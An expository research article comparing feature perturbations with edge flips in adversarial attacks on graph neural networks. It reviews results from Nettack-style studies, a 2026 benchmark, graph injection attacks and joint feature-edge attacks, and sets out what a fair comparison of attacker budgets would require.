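With a random attacker node, features and edges look equally harmful on Cora and CiteSeer. But on Cora the feature attacker could flip up to 14 words, while the edge attacker could flip only one edge. If every flip counts the same, as in Nettack's budget, the edge attack did as much damage with as little as a fourteenth as many flips, though the feature attack usually stopped before using its whole allowance. On PubMed, 25 feature changes of 0.04 add up to 1, which equals one edge flip when the budget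 is the sum of absolute changes. With the budgets matched this way, the edge flip reduced accuracy by 18.8 points and the feature changes reduced it by 4.2.

The results for chosen attackers are harder to compare, because the chosen edge could be anywhere in the graph, including at the victim, whereas the chosen feature attacker was never the victim itself. The last row, where the attacker changes the victim's own features, is a closer match for the edge attack. Using that row shrinks the gap on Cora from 35 points to 24, and the edge attack still does much more damage on all three citation networks.

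On Twitter, feature changes do more damage than edge changes. Users there have 46 neighbours on average, compared with three to five in the citation networks, so adding or removing one matters little. The feature budget was also generous. Finkelshtein and colleagues set out to keep the number and size of the changes below what is typical for a node, but on Twitter the attacker could change about twice as many features as a typical user has, each by 11 times the average non-zero value.

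Changing another user's features did far more damage on Twitter than changing the victim's own, and degree normalisation is a plausible cause. In one GCN layer, a node with 46 neighbours weights its own features by 1/47, or 0.02, and those of a neighbour with no other connections by 1/√(47 × 2), or 0.10. An attacker who controls such a neighbour therefore has about five times as much influence per feature as one who controls the victim.

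The ranking depends on the model too. When Finkelshtein and colleagues attacked a graph attention network, chosen features did more damage than a chosen edge on all three citation networks. On Cora, the feature attack cut accuracy from 78.2% to 58.2%, while the edge attack cut it to 67.8%. For GraphSAGE, edges did more damage on Cora, but features did more on CiteSeer and PubMed.

Some of these reversals may have occurred because the attacker failed to find the most damaging edge. On PubMed, GraphSAGE's accuracy was 64.7% after the attacker flipped an edge chosen from the entire graph, and 64.2% after it flipped an edge at a random node. The entire graph includes every edge that could be flipped at the random node, so the best choice from it should do at least as much damage and probably much more. The attacker ranked edges by a single gradient, which seems to have worked poorly for this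 model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether feature changes can lower GraphSAGE's accuracy more than edge changes can.

### Seven attacks under one protocol

The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues covers seven attacks on the same models and splits. About 99,000 of its 453,000 experiments test attacks, and the rest are training runs to choose the models' settings. Most of the attacks flip edges, but an appendix tests feature variants of five of them.

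Each run has 50 targets: the ten nodes with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest classification margins, the ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. Earlier studies mostly followed Zügner and colleagues, who ignored degree when choosing targets. Including degree lowered the attacks' success rate by about 10 percentage points on average and by 15 on PubMed. The feature variants succeeded in 95% of attacks on low-degree nodes but only 12% of attacks on high-degree nodes. The choice of targets can easily affect the success rate more than whether the attack changes features or edges.

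The table gives the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after evasion attacks. FGA repeatedly makes the flip with the largest gradient, and SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target.

| Attack | Cora, 1 change: edges | Cora, 1 change: features | Cora, 5 changes: edges | Cora, 5 changes: features | PubMed, 5 changes: edges | PubMed, 5 changes: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
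| Nettack | 29.6 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 29.6 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 44.9 | 46.3 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 28.5 | 60.7 | 61.6 | 54.8 | 56.0 |

PRBCD was the strongest attack on Cora with one change, at 32.1% for edges and 31.1% for features. Among the feature variants, Nettack had the best average rank across all models and datasets, followed by FGA. PGD and SGA did much worse.

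Ngo and colleagues conclude that feature attacks largely mirror edge attacks. If so, five word changes would do as much harm as five edge flips, which is hard to reconcile with the two earlier studies. The results are also suspiciously similar. For Nettack on Cora, the two versions differ by at most 0.4 percentage points at every budget from one to five, which is three attacks out of 750 (50 targets in each of 15 runs).

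The feature variants probably could still flip edges and mostly did, which would explain the near-identical results. The benchmark's budget covers both kinds of change, and an attacker who can choose between them will mostly flip edges if those do more damage. SGA and PRBCD were also built for edges alone, and neither GreatX nor DeepRobust, whose code the benchmark reuses, offers PGD on features. If edges did stay fixed, the results need another explanation. Until someone settles this, the appendix is poor evidence about the effect of feature changes alone.

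It is also poor evidence against PGD on real-valued features. Ngo and colleagues describe the features of all three citation networks as binary, so PGD has to convert its fractional values back to 0s and 1s, as it does with edges. A budget of one to five changes also rules out the many small changes that make PGD strong on continuous features. Because the attacks run on a surrogate model, a weak result can also mean that they transferred poorly to the target model.

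PubMed complicates this, because Finkelshtein and colleagues describe its features as word frequencies with an average non-zero value of 0.04. If the benchmark used those values, a Nettack flip that raised an absent word to 1 would give it 25 times the typical weight, a much more extreme edit than an ordinary change of one word.

The benchmark does contain an example of weak attacks hiding possible harm. Its simplest attack uses no gradients and either connects the target to the best-connected node in a random sample or removes one of the target's edges. On an undefended GCN it was the weakest of the seven attacks, with 13.2% of Cora targets misclassified after one flip. But against GRAND, a defence that trains for consistent predictions across random alterations of the graph, it did the most damage in 26 of 30 settings. The optimised attacks had missed edge flips that do more harm, so judging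 GRAND by those attacks alone would underestimate how much edge flips can hurt it.

### Adding new nodes

An attacker who can't edit existing nodes may still be able to add new ones, such as fake accounts, with freely chosen features and a few edges. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proved that adding nodes can do at least as much harm as modifying the existing graph, with an equal or smaller budget.

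The argument converts a modification attack into an injection attack. Suppose the modification attack adds an edge between the target u and a node v. The injection attacker adds a new node w, connects it to both u and v, and chooses w's features so that u gets the same scores as under the modification attack. The attacker can then adjust w's features further, and the best choice does at least as much damage as the modification attack and usually more.

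The theorem assumes a GNN with fixed weights and no ReLUs, a graph without isolated nodes, and no defence. It also assumes that both attackers find their best possible attack, so the result compares how much damage each could do, not how well each searches.

The comparison depends on what each budget counts, though. An injection budget counts nodes, with a separate cap on each node's edges, while a modification budget counts individual changes. In the construction above, the new node counts as 1, the same as the edge it replaces, even though it has two edges and a full row of features. If the new node has 20 words, it would count as 22 under Nettack's budget. The theorem doesn't show that a new node does more harm than 22 well-chosen edge flips. It also doesn't show whether features or edges are responsible for the harm, because a new node uses both.

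The freedom to set features also makes new nodes easier to detect. Chen and colleagues show that, in their construction, no PGD step makes the new node more similar to its target, and most make it less similar. Connected nodes in most of these graphs tend to resemble each other, a property called homophily, so a defender can delete edges between nodes whose features are too dissimilar. In a second theorem, the defender removes every edge between nodes that are no more similar than the least similar connected pair in the original graph. Injection then does no more harm than the edge additions it was built from.

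This second theorem needs a much more artificial setting, in which a node's features depend only on its class. For example, with three classes, every node in the first class has the features (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the other classes have the same numbers in a different order. Real documents on the same topic share only some of their words, so a similarity cut-off will separate real edges from malicious ones less cleanly than in this setting.

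Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments. Injection did more damage than modification against undefended models, but less against models with a defence based on similarity. They then added a term to the attacker's objective that penalises changes in how closely nodes resemble their neighbours. With this penalty, injection did the most damage against the defended models. They tested it against 38 defences on six benchmarks and report that it clearly outperformed earlier injection attacks.

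### Attacking both at once

A joint attack on features and edges could show how much each contributes if researchers also run each part alone. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026) use a joint attack to train a defence in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*. They adapt a pre-trained GNN to a new task by learning prompts, which are small adjustments to its inputs, and train the prompts against altered graphs to make them robust.

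Their JointPGD runs the feature and edge versions of PGD in the same loop, with both gradients taken from one loss. Feature steps have a fixed size, while the edge variables start at zero and move in proportion to their gradient. The projection for edges differs from Xu and colleagues' version: it keeps only the largest edge variables, up to a share r of the number of existing edges, and leaves their values unchanged. At the end, these values serve as the probabilities for drawing whole flips. (The printed formula for clipping the features has its limits swapped and would set every change to −ε, presumably a misprint.)

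Zhang and colleagues report feature attacks, edge attacks and joint attacks separately, for two sets of molecules. The results show how well each fine-tuning method resists each kind of attack, but not which kind is more harmful, because ε and r are set separately and raising either one would strengthen only the kind of attack it controls.

The search may also favour features. Fixed-size steps can move every feature to its limit, however small the gradient, so the feature attack can use nearly all of its budget. But if the edge variables end at around 0.5, the attacker makes only about half of the allowed flips.

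### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing feature changes with edge changes first requires a common measure of the attacker's effort. That effort depends on who controls which node as much as on the kind of change. An author can easily add words or references to a new paper but can hardly alter someone else's published one. Researchers could assign an effort to each kind of change, compare the damage for the same total effort, and then vary the assigned values to see where the ranking flips. In Finkelshtein and colleagues' test on Cora, for example, changing one edge at a random node did as much damage as changing up to 14 words at such a node. If an edge takes an attacker more than 14 times as much effort to change as a word, changing words does more damage for the same effort.

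The changes should also be equally easy to detect. Nettack's two rules don't ensure this, because one applies to node degrees and the other to words. The similarity between a node and its neighbours could serve as a common scale, since both new words and new edges alter it. Each attack's budget could then be set so that the same detector flags the same share of altered nodes. Both attackers should be able to optimise against that detector, because otherwise the comparison would favour whichever attack happened to avoid it.

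Finally, the comparison needs the strongest known attack for each kind of change, run on the same model and targets. For real-valued features, that is PGD with a suitable loss and several random starts. For edges, the comparison needs at least PRBCD and EvA, because EvA does more damage with larger budgets but PRBCD does more when only one flip is allowed.

Even the strongest known attack gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. Proving that edges can do more damage than features requires an edge attack that does more than any feature attack could within the same budget. Certificates like those for binary node attributes can give an upper limit on the damage from feature attacks. Zügner and colleagues' comparison on the surrogate comes closest to meeting this standard, because the best set of words for each rival class is easy to compute there. Proving the opposite, that features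 can do more damage, would require an upper limit on the damage from edge flips, which is harder to calculate because each flip also changes the normalisation.
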